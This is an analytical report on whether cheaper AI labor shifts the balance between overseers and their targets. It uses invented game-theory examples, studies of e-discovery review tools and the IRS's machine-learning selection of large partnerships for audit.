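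However, the investigation found no systemic underpayment. The tuning may have done less harm than critics believed, or the regulators may not have looked hard enough. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America took the second view, complaining that the regulators had examined only one insurer and one program and that the agreement changed little. The law gave the regulators access to the system, but they still needed the skill and staff to work out what it was doing.

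In tax, the overseer mostly has the advantage in private data. The IRS has everyone's returns and the terms of every settlement it has made, while a taxpayer knows only its own. A big accounting firm sees many clients' settlements, which narrows the difference. The Engstroms doubt that courts could build a public tool to compete with Colossus, because courts lack data on settlements. A tax authority has that data and could use it to forecast which adjustments would survive a challenge.

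Merging companies and AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the important data themselves. An agency can subpoena copies of their records, but the company will have had years to build tools around them, and the agency may not get the company's own analysis. David Engstrom notes in *Digital Civil Procedure* that judges will have to decide which machine outputs count as work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that an opponent usually can't see. If a company's forecasts qualify, the agency could read the underlying documents without learning how likely the company thinks it is to lose.

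When companies settle the cases they are most likely to lose, agencies could suffer too, though more slowly than injured customers do. An agency still collects the settlements, so its yearly results may look fine while the cases that reach a ruling set precedents against it. As a repeat player, the agency can refuse to settle a strong case and ask for a ruling, but it then has to give up guaranteed money, tie up scarce trial lawyers and recognize which cases are worth the trouble.

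The need for skilled people is the one part of the pessimistic case that applies in every field. Even the IRS, with data that no taxpayer can match, needs people to build the tools, tune them and defend the results, and it has been losing staff. Researchers could test the pessimistic case by comparing how well an overseer does against rich targets and targets of modest means, before and after both sides adopt AI. If money and skill matter as much as the pessimists think, the overseer's results should worsen mainly against the rich targets.

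## A model of when cheaper work changes who wins

Curl and colleagues think cheap AI labor may favor neither side in legal services, whereas optimists and pessimists both expect it to favor someone. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side has the better lawyers, so a better brief does little for a client whose opponent also files a better one.

Extra work by lawyers can help a client even when it improves nobody's argument, because it can make the case more expensive for the opponent, and the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. Curl and colleagues' main historical example is the digitization of documents in lawsuits, but they see something similar in contracts. Merger and acquisition agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates argues that they grew longer to address real legal risks, so some of the extra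 work may have been worth doing.

The argument has exceptions, which Curl and colleagues acknowledge. Estate planning, for instance, usually involves no opponent, so cheaper work should simply lower its price. Overseers' work is only partly a contest. A tax examiner faces an opponent but also has to establish facts that the opponent's skill can't change, such as whether a partnership really paid for something it deducted.

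### One overseer, one target and a tenfold fall in price

This example uses invented numbers and does not come from the literature. An overseer has a budget of 1 and its target has a budget of 20. A unit of work costs 1, so the overseer can do 1 unit and the target can do 20. AI then cuts the price to 0.1 for both, so the overseer can do 10 units and the target can do 200. The effect on the overseer depends on how work turns into results.

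Suppose the overseer and its target dispute the value of a building, and the overseer's chance of winning equals its share of all the work done. Before AI, the overseer does 1 unit of work and the target does 20, so the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8 percent. With AI, each side does ten times as much work, and the chance is 10/(10 + 200), still 4.8 percent. The formula is crude because real courts also consider the facts and the law. Including them would raise or lower the chance, but AI still wouldn't change it. For example, if the overseer's case were so strong that each unit of its work counted as much as 20 of the target's, it would win half the time both before and after the price fell.

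This result assumes that the target does ten times as much work instead of keeping the savings. If it still did only 20 units, the overseer's chance would rise to 10/30, or 33 percent. A simple economic model suggests that targets often won't keep the savings. Suppose two equal opponents dispute an amount V, and each can spend any amount. If both are doing x units of work, one more unit adds V/(4x) to a side's expected winnings, so each adds work until V/(4x) equals the price of a unit. Each side then spends V/4 in total, which in a $1 million dispute is $250,000 whether a unit of work costs $1,000 or $100.

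The model assumes that more work always helps. That assumption fails if a court limits the length of briefs, or if the target has already bought nearly all the legal work it can use, as optimists believe the largest companies have. The model also assumes that both sides get cheap work at the same time. If the target got it a year before the overseer did, the overseer's chance of winning during that year would be 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. Finally, the model assumes that winning depends on the ratio of the two efforts. If it depended on the difference between them, cheaper work would hurt the overseer, because the difference would grow from 19 units to 190.

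The result changes if the overseer is searching a fixed set of records for one violation. If each unit of work has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a violation that earlier work missed, the overall chance of finding it is 1 − exp(−0.1 × effort), where exp is the exponential function and effort is the number of units of work. One unit gives a 9.5 percent chance, and ten units give 63 percent. This is the optimists' best case because the target's budget does not appear in the formula.

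The target can respond as the partnership did in the earlier example, by making the records ten times larger at no extra cost. Each unit of the overseer's work then covers a tenth as large a share of them, and the chance of finding the violation falls back to 1 − exp(−0.01 × 10), or 9.5 percent. If the records only triple in size, the overseer keeps part of its gain and finds the violation 28 percent of the time.

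The table adds the outcome gap, which here compares the overseer with one that has the target's budget of 20.

| How work turns into results | Chance before AI | Chance after AI | Outcome gap before | Outcome gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance equals share of all work done | 4.8% | 4.8% | 45 points | 45 points |
| Search of fixed records | 9.5% | 63% | 77 points | 37 points |
| Search of records that grow tenfold | 9.5% | 9.5% | 77 points | 77 points |

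The calculations so far apply when AI can do the whole job. Now suppose that a case takes the overseer 100 hours, and AI can take over only the 40 hours spent on reading and drafting. The other 60 go to interviews, negotiation and decisions that a person has to make. A tenfold fall in the cost of reading and drafting reduces the case to the equivalent of 64 hours, so the overseer can finish 1.56 times as many cases. Even if the AI were free, the overseer could finish only 1.67 times as many. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies whenever only part of a job can be sped up. If the same limit applied to the search of fixed records, the overseer could do 1.56 units of work instead of 10, and its chance of finding the violation would rise from 9.5 percent to only 14.5 percent.

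This limit can also shift the odds in a contest where AI would otherwise have changed neither side's chances. If AI can do 40 percent of the overseer's work and 90 percent of the target's, the overseer's chance of winning the argument about the building falls from 4.8 to 1.5 percent. With the percentages reversed, it rises to 14 percent. So the claim that neither side gains holds only if AI speeds up both sides' work about equally. It's hard to say in general whose work AI can do more of. A target can send out a document that nobody has read closely, whereas an official usually has to take responsibility for a finding. On the other hand, if optimists are right that checking a claim takes less work than faking one, the overseer has less to do.

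### The people who have to decide

Curl and colleagues point out that even if legal tasks became practically free, a judge would still have to resolve the dispute, and a company would still have to understand a contract before signing it. They cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's very rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could respond by making it harder to sue, restricting the use of AI, taking longer over cases or delegating more of them.

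Debt collection gives some idea of what to expect. Technology made it easy to buy old debts and sue over them, and the number of such lawsuits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts handed cases to assistants or held sessions without a judge. Hiring more judges would help but would be expensive. Arbel calculates that moving all US spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30 percent, though they would probably need to double it.

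AI may also speed up the courts, and an early report from Brazil suggests it already has there. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges with AI altogether. They think the US Constitution probably requires human federal judges, but say their wish to keep people involved is a normative position rather than an empirical finding. So this limit on how much AI can speed up the courts is partly a choice. A government could let AI decide minor disputes over penalties if it accepted the risk of more mistakes and its courts allowed it.

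Slow courts matter to an overseer mostly when it finds many more violations than before. In the example, the overseer's chance of finding a violation in fixed records and winning the dispute rises from 0.45 percent before AI (9.5 percent of 4.8 percent) to 3 percent afterwards. That is a big improvement, even though the overseer argues no better than before. But the courts would have to hear more than six times as many disputes. If they can't, the overseer has to drop or settle most of the new cases, and targets that know this can offer smaller settlements.

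### When the target can change the violation

Economists often study enforcement with *inspection games*, in which one player decides whether to check and the other whether to break a rule. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the basic version. A check costs the inspector k, and catching a violation brings a reward r, larger than k. The inspector would stop checking if everybody obeyed, but people would break the rule if nobody checked. The players settle where the inspector gains nothing by checking more or less. At that point the expected reward from a check equals its cost, so the violation rate is k/r. If a check costs $1,000 and a catch is worth $5,000, 20 percent of people break the rule. If AI cuts the cost of a check to $100, the violation rate falls to 2 percent.

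This result is as good as anything the optimists claim, but it assumes perfectly rational players who randomize and an inspector who can afford unlimited checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor with limited capacity, who checks 8 of an organization's 20 data safeguards and spots a defect in a checked safeguard 80 percent of the time. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of catching a given defect in one audit, and about 69 percent over three yearly audits. The paper recommends automating checks, which raises the detection rate at almost no extra cost, and choosing the riskiest safeguards to check. Yet perfect detection in the same 8 safeguards would raise the yearly chance only to 40 percent, while checking all 20 at the original detection rate would raise it to 80 percent. In this example, AI helps far more by letting the auditor check more safeguards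 than by improving detection in those already checked.

In a classical game by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalizes, the game ends once the inspector discovers a violation. Many real targets of inspection can instead carry on in a slightly different way. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this possibility as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and penalizes the harm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign its conduct. A redesign produces a modified violation, which the regulator has to detect again.

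Because the penalties have an upper limit, the game has three possible equilibria, meaning patterns of behavior that neither player would gain by leaving on its own:

- *full compliance*, in which the firm never starts;
- *harm until recognition*, in which it stops once the regulator has caught on;
- *persistent redesign*, in which it changes the violation after each penalty and continues.

(They are *Markov perfect* equilibria, so each player's choice depends on the current state of the game and not on how the players got there.)

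Jin and colleagues show that AI monitoring can move the firm from a strategy of persistent redesign to one of harm until recognition, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that threshold, better monitoring may bring the regulator more cases without reducing total harm.

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a threshold like this can arise. A firm earns $1 million a month from a harmful practice and pays a $3 million fine each time the agency catches it. Designing a new version of the practice costs $2 million, so a new version is profitable only if it runs for more than five months before the agency catches it. The original version, which costs nothing to design, is profitable only if it runs for more than three months.

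| Months until the agency catches on | What the firm does | Cases for the agency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Redesigns after every fine | 1 a year | Continuous |
| 6 | Redesigns after every fine | 2 a year | Continuous |
| 4 | Stops after the first fine | 1 in total | 4 months |
| 2 | Never starts | None | None |

An agency that cuts its detection time from twelve months to six handles twice as many cases and collects twice as much in fines. Those figures will look excellent in its annual report, but the public will suffer exactly as much harm as before. However, the firm's yearly profit from the practice will have fallen from $7 million to $2 million, so the agency is closer to the threshold, and its investment is wasted only if it stops there. A larger fine could also get the agency over the threshold. If the fine were $5 million, a firm that expected to run each version for only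 six months would give up after the first.

AI can help the firm too. If it cuts the cost of a redesign to $500,000, a new version pays for itself after three and a half months, and an agency that takes four months no longer stops the practice. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where the regulator has to invest more to deter a firm that can use AI to redesign more cheaply. This should worry small overseers most, since they are the most likely to buy a little AI and stop. They have less to worry about where targets can't easily redesign, as when a taxpayer has already left income off last year's return.

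Jin and colleagues also consider regulators whose staff must review whatever the AI flags. When staff time is short, the share of false alarms matters as much as the ability to detect violations. For example, an agency might be able to review 100 alerts a year. If its tool raises 100 alerts and 80 are real, the staff confirm 80 violations. A more sensitive tool might detect 100 real violations but raise 500 alerts. The staff can still review only 100 of them, and unless they can tell which are the most promising, they will confirm about 20 violations, a quarter as many as with the first tool.

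A related law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, distinguishes detection from recognition and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns of conduct. If that's right, software trained on past violations may help less than hoped when an agency's targets keep changing their methods. The article also finds enforcers and violators adapting to each other in phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where evasion is common and the conduct is more clearly illegal than in antitrust.

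People do adapt to inspectors. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a randomized trial of audits on vendors who sold illegal fish in Chile, and used mystery shoppers to see what the vendors did each day. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. Very frequent audits also worked less well, which goes beyond the theory above, where extra monitoring below the threshold is merely useless. An information campaign for consumers was almost as cost-effective as the audits. The trial didn't involve AI, and a fish vendor can probably adapt faster than a large company can restructure its business.

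More data doesn't have to lead to this kind of chase. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an overseer that uses records of past violations to decide where and how closely to look. The records are worthless if the overseer looks only where it expects the best immediate result, but when it also checks in order to learn, it stays vigilant and the people it monitors commit fewer violations. An overseer with cheap AI labor could apply this by using some of the hours it saves to check cases that its software doesn't flag.

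### Where the positions part

The optimists, the pessimists and those who expect no change could each be right about different overseers. They disagree about whether the volume of material grows, whether detection leads to action, whether the overseer must answer everything it receives, who sets the deadlines, who pays, and whether the side with the better tool wins.

In the example, the difference between 63 percent and 9.5 percent comes entirely from growth in volume. Those who expect an arms race think targets will produce more because they can. Optimists answer that many targets have a limited amount to file. The extra material may also come from the public. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FDIC, a US bank regulator, closed 21 percent more complaints and call records in 2025 than in 2024, while conducting only about 825 consumer compliance examinations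 across about 2,755 banks. Nobody has shown that AI caused the increase.

Detecting more violations changes little if officials ignore the software or have no time to follow up. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* is examining whether US inspectors act on machine-learning predictions of Clean Air Act violations, and interviews are planned to find out what stands in their way. A better model may not help much if inspectors often disregard the predictions, but if they mostly follow them, the remaining limit is staff and court time, which a legislature can pay for.

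An overseer that may choose its cases can treat a surge in material as a larger pool to pick from, but one that must answer everything gets a longer queue. The IRS is mostly in the first situation when it selects returns to examine, and a patent office is in the second. This matters even when both have identical software, because the patent office can't use it to skip applications that look harmless.

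Deadlines and costs determine how much a target gains by adding work. Padding a record is attractive if the overseer has to read it by a fixed date, but much less so if the overseer's time starts only when the target has handed over everything in usable form. The rules can also stop the two sides from competing over a question. US federal judges may appoint a neutral expert whom both sides pay, which Curl and colleagues list as one way to avoid a battle between rival experts. If a neutral expert valued the building, the target's 20-to-1 spending advantage would matter less.

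Pessimists put the most weight on the quality of the tools. Suppose the overseer's AI gets only half as much done for the same money as the target's. In the argument over the building, the overseer's chance drops from 4.8 to 2.4 percent, which is worse than if neither side had AI. In the search of fixed records, its chance is 39 percent, compared with 63 percent with the better tool, but that is still four times its chance without AI.

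## E-discovery: does cheaper document review narrow the gap?

US courts have accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) since 2012, so litigants have had more than a decade of experience with cheaper document review. People still disagree about where the savings went. Discovery should have become cheaper if the parties kept them, but the cost of a lawsuit may hardly have changed if they used them to demand and hand over more documents.

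### Who searches and who pays

The side that holds the documents searches them and usually pays for the search, so the requesting side can raise its opponent's costs by asking for more. The producing side can do the same by handing over more to read. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, point out that the cost of reading what is produced is the main limit on how much the requesting side asks for. The producing side also knows best which documents would hurt it, and it gains by handing over few of those.

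Defendants usually pay more for discovery than plaintiffs do. A 2009 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found that discovery cost about $5,400 for a typical defendant and $3,000 for a typical plaintiff. In very large cases, discovery can account for three-quarters of all spending on the lawsuit. A plaintiff with a weak case can exploit this expense, because the defendant may settle rather than pay for the search.

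When a public agency or an injured worker sues a large company, the company therefore tends to have the bigger budget and the bigger discovery bill. Software that cuts the bill helps the company first. In a 2014 dispute between a partnership and the IRS, for example, an expert testified that TAR would cut discovery costs from $500,000 to $80,000. The partnership, which had to produce the documents, stood to save the difference. An overseer in the IRS's position gains only if the cheaper search finds more of the evidence it needs, or if the judge lets it request more documents.

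### How the software works

TAR has changed over the years, but most versions follow these steps:

1. Lawyers collect documents from the people involved in the dispute, often using search terms to discard the obviously irrelevant ones.
2. They label a first batch, the *seed set*, as relevant or irrelevant.
3. The software learns which features, such as particular words, distinguish the two groups. It then ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
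4. In older systems, lawyers stop labeling once the software has enough examples, and choose a cutoff in the ranking. In newer ones, which use *continuous active learning*, the software keeps presenting the most promising documents for people to label, and updates its ranking until few relevant ones turn up.
5. Lawyers validate the result by labeling a random sample and estimating how much the search missed.

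For the last step, National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024) recommends a procedure from a 2018 antitrust case over chicken prices. Reviewers checked a sample from the whole collection, including documents that people had already read and rejected, without knowing their earlier labels.

Two measures of how well a search did are *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and *precision*, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents, 100 of them relevant. A search that picks out 120 documents, including 80 relevant ones, has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 67 percent. If the lawyers lower the cutoff and pick out 300 documents, including 95 relevant ones, recall rises to 95 percent but precision falls to 32 percent. The opponent receives 15 more relevant documents and 165 more irrelevant ones.

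### Software against human reviewers

The federal judge who first approved TAR relied partly on a comparison in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The data came from a 2009 contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organized. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, in response to mock legal requests, such as one for everything about destroying documents. Law students and professional reviewers separately labeled samples from the same collection. If a team appealed a label, a senior lawyer decided whether it was right.

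On average, the TAR teams found 76.7 percent of the relevant documents and the human reviewers found 59.3 percent, though that difference could have been due to chance. The difference in precision was much larger, with 84.7 percent for the teams and 31.7 percent for the reviewers. The teams also read only 1.9 percent of the collection. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that the reviewers had missed and judged 65 percent of the misses to be plain errors rather than close calls. One was an email whose author expected to be "shredding 'till 11am."

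Grossman and Cormack studied five searches by two of the contest's eleven teams, which they picked as the most likely to beat manual review. Cormack belonged to one of the teams. The results show what experts could do with TAR, and an ordinary law firm might have done much worse.

Large language models don't need a seed set. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and the model labels every document. In 2024, Grossman, Cormack and a colleague wrote in the National Law Review that nobody had yet shown this to work better than TAR. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a direct test on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a generative AI tool called aiR found 88 percent of the relevant documents, while 24 people using older software found 64 percent. The AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, and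 the review with older software took 1,123 hours. The AI's precision was lower, at 29 percent against 39 percent. Relativity, which sells both tools, argued on its blog that finding more relevant documents can justify retrieving more irrelevant ones.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the two scores measured different tasks. The older software's score counted only documents that it picked and a junior reviewer then approved, whereas nobody filtered the AI's picks. The junior reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the test's expert considered relevant, so even perfect software would have scored badly with them. The difference between the tools shrinks or reverses when both do the same task:

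| Who has the final say | Recall, generative AI | Recall, older software |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers for the older software, nobody for the AI (the published comparison) | 88% | 64% |
| Reviewers for both | 59.5% | 64% |
| Nobody for either | 88% | 97% |

The older software reached 97 percent by passing along about three-quarters of the collection, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. A version of TAR that Cormack and Grossman designed themselves is a fairer comparison. After learning from 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels, it roughly matched the AI, and it needed under an hour to prepare the documents and a few seconds to run on an ordinary computer. At the reviewers' pace in the Redgrave test, producing 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours. Generative AI therefore saves labor, but decade-old methods could already have provided most of the saving. If cheap review alone were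 enough to shift the balance between opponents, some of that shift should have happened by now.

All these scores depend on whose judgment counts as correct, and lawyers often disagree. Two teams relabeled documents from an earlier merger review. Of the documents that either a given team or the original reviewers called relevant, only about 16 percent were called relevant by both. A difference of a few points in recall is therefore weak evidence that one tool is better.

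A bigger budget doesn't clearly buy better review either. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* describes a 2026 comparison of nine language models in which the most expensive ranked next to last. The cheapest cost one sixty-eighth as much and came fairly close to the top model. But a company that sells review services ran the test, and 100 documents are too few to rank models reliably. The price of a large review can also be hard to learn. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use of aiR a subscription includes or what it charges for more.

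### The forecast of falling costs

Engstrom and Gelbach expect TAR to reduce the total cost of discovery and narrow the cost gap between the parties. Engstrom is pessimistic about tools such as Colossus, so the forecast doesn't come from general enthusiasm for legal technology.

They doubt that the supply of documents is endless, because much of discovery concerns messages between people, who can write only so many. They cite a forecast that the average business user's daily emails would grow only from 122 to 126 between 2015 and 2019. They also argue that TAR replaces many of the hours that lawyers spend reading, which are a major expense. The argument about reading has held up well, but the limit on messages looks weaker now that AI can draft emails and transcribe every meeting.

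TAR should narrow the difference between the parties' costs because the producing side has more to read. Say a company must search a million documents to produce 50,000, and reading costs $1 a document. The company pays $1 million, and its opponent pays $50,000 to read what is produced. If TAR lets the company read only 50,000 documents, both sides pay the same. But the opponent can use TAR too. If it cuts both bills by 95 percent, the company pays $50,000 and the opponent pays $2,500, which is still a ratio of 20 to 1. Engstrom and Gelbach concede that the asymmetry may not change in such a case. In dollars, though, the difference falls from $950,000 to $47,500, and a defendant deciding whether to settle presumably cares more about dollars than the ratio.

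Lower costs would also weaken the case for some rules that restrict discovery, such as proportionality. Since 2015, the federal rules have limited discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case, considering the money at stake, the parties' resources and the burden of the search. A company with cheap software would find it harder to argue that a request is too burdensome. Engstrom and Gelbach expect fights over proportionality to mostly die down.

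The other concerns how much a plaintiff must know before suing. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state a plausible claim before they can get discovery, partly to spare defendants the expense. Some plaintiffs can't state one without documents that only the defendant has. If discovery costs defendants less, courts have less reason to turn such plaintiffs away. Public enforcers would benefit less from a looser rule, since many can demand records before they sue.

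Engstrom and Gelbach recognize that the main weakness in their forecast is that studies of TAR's savings assume the rest of litigation stays the same. If judges respond to cheaper searches by allowing broader requests, the cost per document can fall sharply while the total cost stays the same.

### Has the volume grown instead?

Large companies reported that their average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures can't show whether TAR led to an arms race, because courts had not yet approved it and few lawyers used it. The increase fits a simpler explanation, that email and cheap storage multiplied the documents while lawyers still read them one at a time. The figures also cover every kind of litigation expense, and companies that wanted tighter limits on discovery had a reason to stress how much it cost.

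There are few later figures that could settle the question. Engstrom and Gelbach complained in 2020 that few researchers had studied litigation costs carefully, and that much of the best evidence dated from the 1970s and 1980s. Federal Judicial Center studies put discovery at half of litigation costs in 1998 but only 20 to 27 percent in 2009. These figures don't suggest runaway growth, but the 1998 figure covers only cases with some discovery, and both studies predate widespread use of TAR. By 2018, 54 percent of companies in one survey had used TAR, but nobody seems to have published a good comparison of their discovery bills before and after. Billable hours at the largest US law firms were nearly flat in 2025, which gives no clear sign that cheaper review reduced lawyers' total work, but those hours include much more than discovery.

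Individual court decisions support both answers. In 2013, in Chevron's lawsuit against the lawyer Steven Donziger, a judge rejected a complaint about burdensome discovery and noted that technology-assisted review (TAR) allowed review at a "fraction of the cost." Rulings like this could easily start an arms race, because cheaper searches would justify larger ones.

A court took the opposite approach in July 2026, in a proposed class action against LinkedIn described in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026). Peck, the judge who approved TAR in 2012, now writes for the law firm DLA Piper. LinkedIn selected documents with 25 search strings and then used aiR to identify the relevant ones. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of the 19 people whose records it was searching, two of whom alone had more than 800 gigabytes. The judge refused, partly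 because processing and storing several terabytes, and having people check the results, would have been expensive. The plaintiffs did ask for much more material, as the arms-race view predicts, but the proportionality rule stopped them from getting it. Parties evidently still fight over proportionality, and the volume of discovery depends on judges as well as on the cost of review.

### Who controls the search

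Even when document review gets cheaper, the side producing the documents still runs the search. It usually chooses the search terms, labels the documents or writes the prompt, sets the cutoff and checks the result. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano, who described at least six ways lawyers could use document-review tools to hide damaging evidence while appearing to comply.

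High recall offers limited protection because it counts every relevant document equally. Suppose a company has 1,000 relevant documents, and the 20 that matter most discuss a safety defect under a code name. If the company's lawyers label any of these they review as irrelevant, the software will learn to rank the others low too. The search could miss all 20 and still have a recall of 98 percent.

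Honest producers can also overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. In the Redgrave test, the human team's own quality check indicated that it had found 100 percent of them, but the real figure was 64 percent. Cameron explains that the check followed the usual practice of sampling the documents the team had set aside unread, so it couldn't detect relevant ones that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A blind sample of the whole collection, as in the chicken case, would have included some of those.

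The requesting side may never learn how good the check was. The LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for error rates and other validation results, but according to Peck, the judge required them to show a specific deficiency first. That is hard to do without the validation results, which are one of the best places to find a deficiency. LinkedIn did disclose which tool it was using and that people checked samples of the tool's decisions, and the plaintiffs never challenged the use of AI.

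Judges have sometimes made TAR more open by urging the producing side to share its seed set, and a few have required it. Some academics would go further and have the requesting side train the software, although the producing side would still have to remove privileged documents first. These remedies suit generative AI less well because it has no seed set to share. The prompt now serves much the same purpose, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential. A court that wants the same openness will have to decide whether the requesting side may see the prompt.

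Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, objects to technology-assisted review (TAR) even when both sides use it honestly. The software gives no reasons that a litigant could connect to the issues in the case. Litigants must either trust a process they can't follow or hire an expert, whose fee could use up the value of a small claim. Most of the early rulings didn't face this problem because both sides were rich, as with the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale. Endo still thinks TAR can be useful in smaller cases. An employee suing a multinational for discrimination might need a year of emails from three supervisors. That could be more than 100,000 documents, and TAR might be the only affordable way to search them.

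Language models can explain their choices in plain English, which answers part of Endo's objection. But a fluent explanation can mislead. Redgrave showed its expert the AI's reasoning on 151 close calls. The expert changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. Cameron points out that without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the first expert or merely persuaded them.

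Unlike Endo's employee, a public agency can hire one expert for many cases and keep track of which companies' searches turned out to be incomplete. But an agency without technical staff has to trust the other side's search much as the employee does.

### When the government holds the documents

In criminal cases, the government often has more money and more documents than the defendant, who depends on the government to search those documents. *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, requires prosecutors to give the defense any important evidence that suggests innocence or undermines a prosecution witness. Hartline and colleagues study what happens when prosecutors use TAR to sort through digital evidence.

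TAR finds more of whatever its users label as relevant. Investigators might seize a million files, of which 5,000 incriminate the defendant and 50 support an alibi in quite different words. If prosecutors label only the incriminating files as relevant, the software is likely to rank the alibi files near the end of the queue. The prosecutors could then stop after 20,000 files with a strong case and never see them. A random sample of 20,000 files would contain one of them on average.

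Hartline and colleagues ran simulations on artificial data to see how prosecutors could avoid missing evidence that helps the defense. For some arrangements of the evidence, it was better to search for this evidence and incriminating evidence in separate runs of the software than to search for both at once. In a single run, prosecutors might stop once the incriminating documents ran out. The simulations used no real cases or commercial tools, and they don't measure how often prosecutors miss evidence that helps the defense.

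A second run may not always be legal. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of seized files that fall outside the warrant, even if some of them would help the defendant. Hartline and colleagues suggest that when staff separate the files the warrant covers from those it doesn't, courts should at least let them label any helpful files they come across as relevant.

Where a second run is legal, prosecutors have little official guidance on whether to do one. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors doesn't mention TAR, and courts haven't settled whether prosecutors violate *Brady* by failing to disclose evidence they hold but don't know about. Hartline and colleagues think prosecutors should be responsible for such evidence whether or not they knew about it, which would give prosecutors a stronger reason to look.

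## Tax enforcement: does better detection become more tax collected?

A tax agency already holds much of the evidence that a litigant would have to request from an opponent. Partnerships file their returns with the IRS, and software can score all of them. But a suspicious score brings in no money until an examiner establishes an error and the taxpayer accepts it or loses a dispute over it. People who disagree about AI in tax enforcement mostly disagree about how many suspicious returns will produce revenue.

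### Eighty-two partnerships

Through its Large Partnership Compliance program, set up in 2021, the IRS tried to use AI on some of the country's wealthiest taxpayers. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) describes how the agency chose its first cases from returns for tax year 2021. The agency first decided which partnerships counted as large, then used machine-learning software to look for anomalies in their returns, such as expenses far above those of other partnerships. Specialists had already told the software's developers which kinds of transactions they considered risky. Finally, staff reviewed a selection of returns from a range of industries and chose which to examine, adding a few partnerships involved in related transactions.

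| Stage | Partnership returns |
|---|---|
| Assets above $10 million, screened by the software | 282,884 |
| Large enough for the program | 1,617 |
| Reviewed by staff | 150 |
| Selected for examination | 82 |
| Closed by the end of 2025 | 36 |
| Closed with no change | 33 |

The 1,617 were the partnerships that the IRS classed as large, whether or not it suspected them of wrongdoing. The 82 it selected had average assets of more than $10 billion.

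Of the 36 closed cases, 33 (92 percent) ended with no change to the return. TIGTA redacted how many of the other three ended in an adjustment and how many the IRS closed without examination, so the program had probably produced one or two adjustments in about two years.

These early results may make the program look worse than it is. Forty-three examinations were still open, three cases had no examiner yet, and IRS managers say that examinations which find nothing tend to close sooner. Even so, the program has a lot of ground to make up. The no-change rate for all partnership examinations was 47 percent for tax year 2021. To beat that, the program would need adjustments in at least 41 of the 46 remaining cases. (The 47 percent will probably fall too, as slower examinations close.)

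A high no-change rate could mean that the software picked the wrong partnerships. It looks for anomalies, but a business with $10 billion in assets may be unusual for honest reasons, and a scheme that hundreds of partnerships use won't look unusual. The examiners may also have missed real violations, because tracing a transaction through many tiers of owners is difficult even when the right partnerships are selected. The IRS tested the model before using it but ran no pilot, so there is no comparison group that could separate these explanations. It has since begun reviewing a sample of returns in which the model found no risk, which should at least show what the model misses.

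The IRS ran the software only once for the year, partly because it had too few people to review and examine more returns. As a result, the program never considered 2,204 returns that partnerships filed after February 2023. Running the software again would have cost little, but staff would have had to review the results, so the software was not what kept the number of examinations low.

### The letters that led nowhere

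The same shortage affected a much simpler check that doesn't require AI. A partnership's assets should equal its liabilities plus its partners' capital, and its closing balance for one year should match its opening balance for the next. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy and asked them to explain or correct it.

A third of the partnerships, 163, never replied. The IRS accepted 138 of the 320 replies and rejected 182, often because the partnership had sent too little evidence. So 345 partnerships, or 71 percent, hadn't satisfactorily explained their discrepancies. In April 2024 the IRS decided not to examine any of them.

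The IRS gave two reasons, too few staff and too little time. Two agents were supposed to review each reply at the same time, but because of the staff shortage, the second review began only after the first had ended. The IRS also usually avoids starting an examination with less than 12 months left before the legal deadline. But a return filed in September 2022, the extended due date for most partnerships, still had about 17 months left in April 2024, so the lack of staff presumably mattered more for those partnerships. The IRS wanted its staff for higher-priority work, including the 82 large partnerships, so fewer examiners were left for suspects found by a different method.

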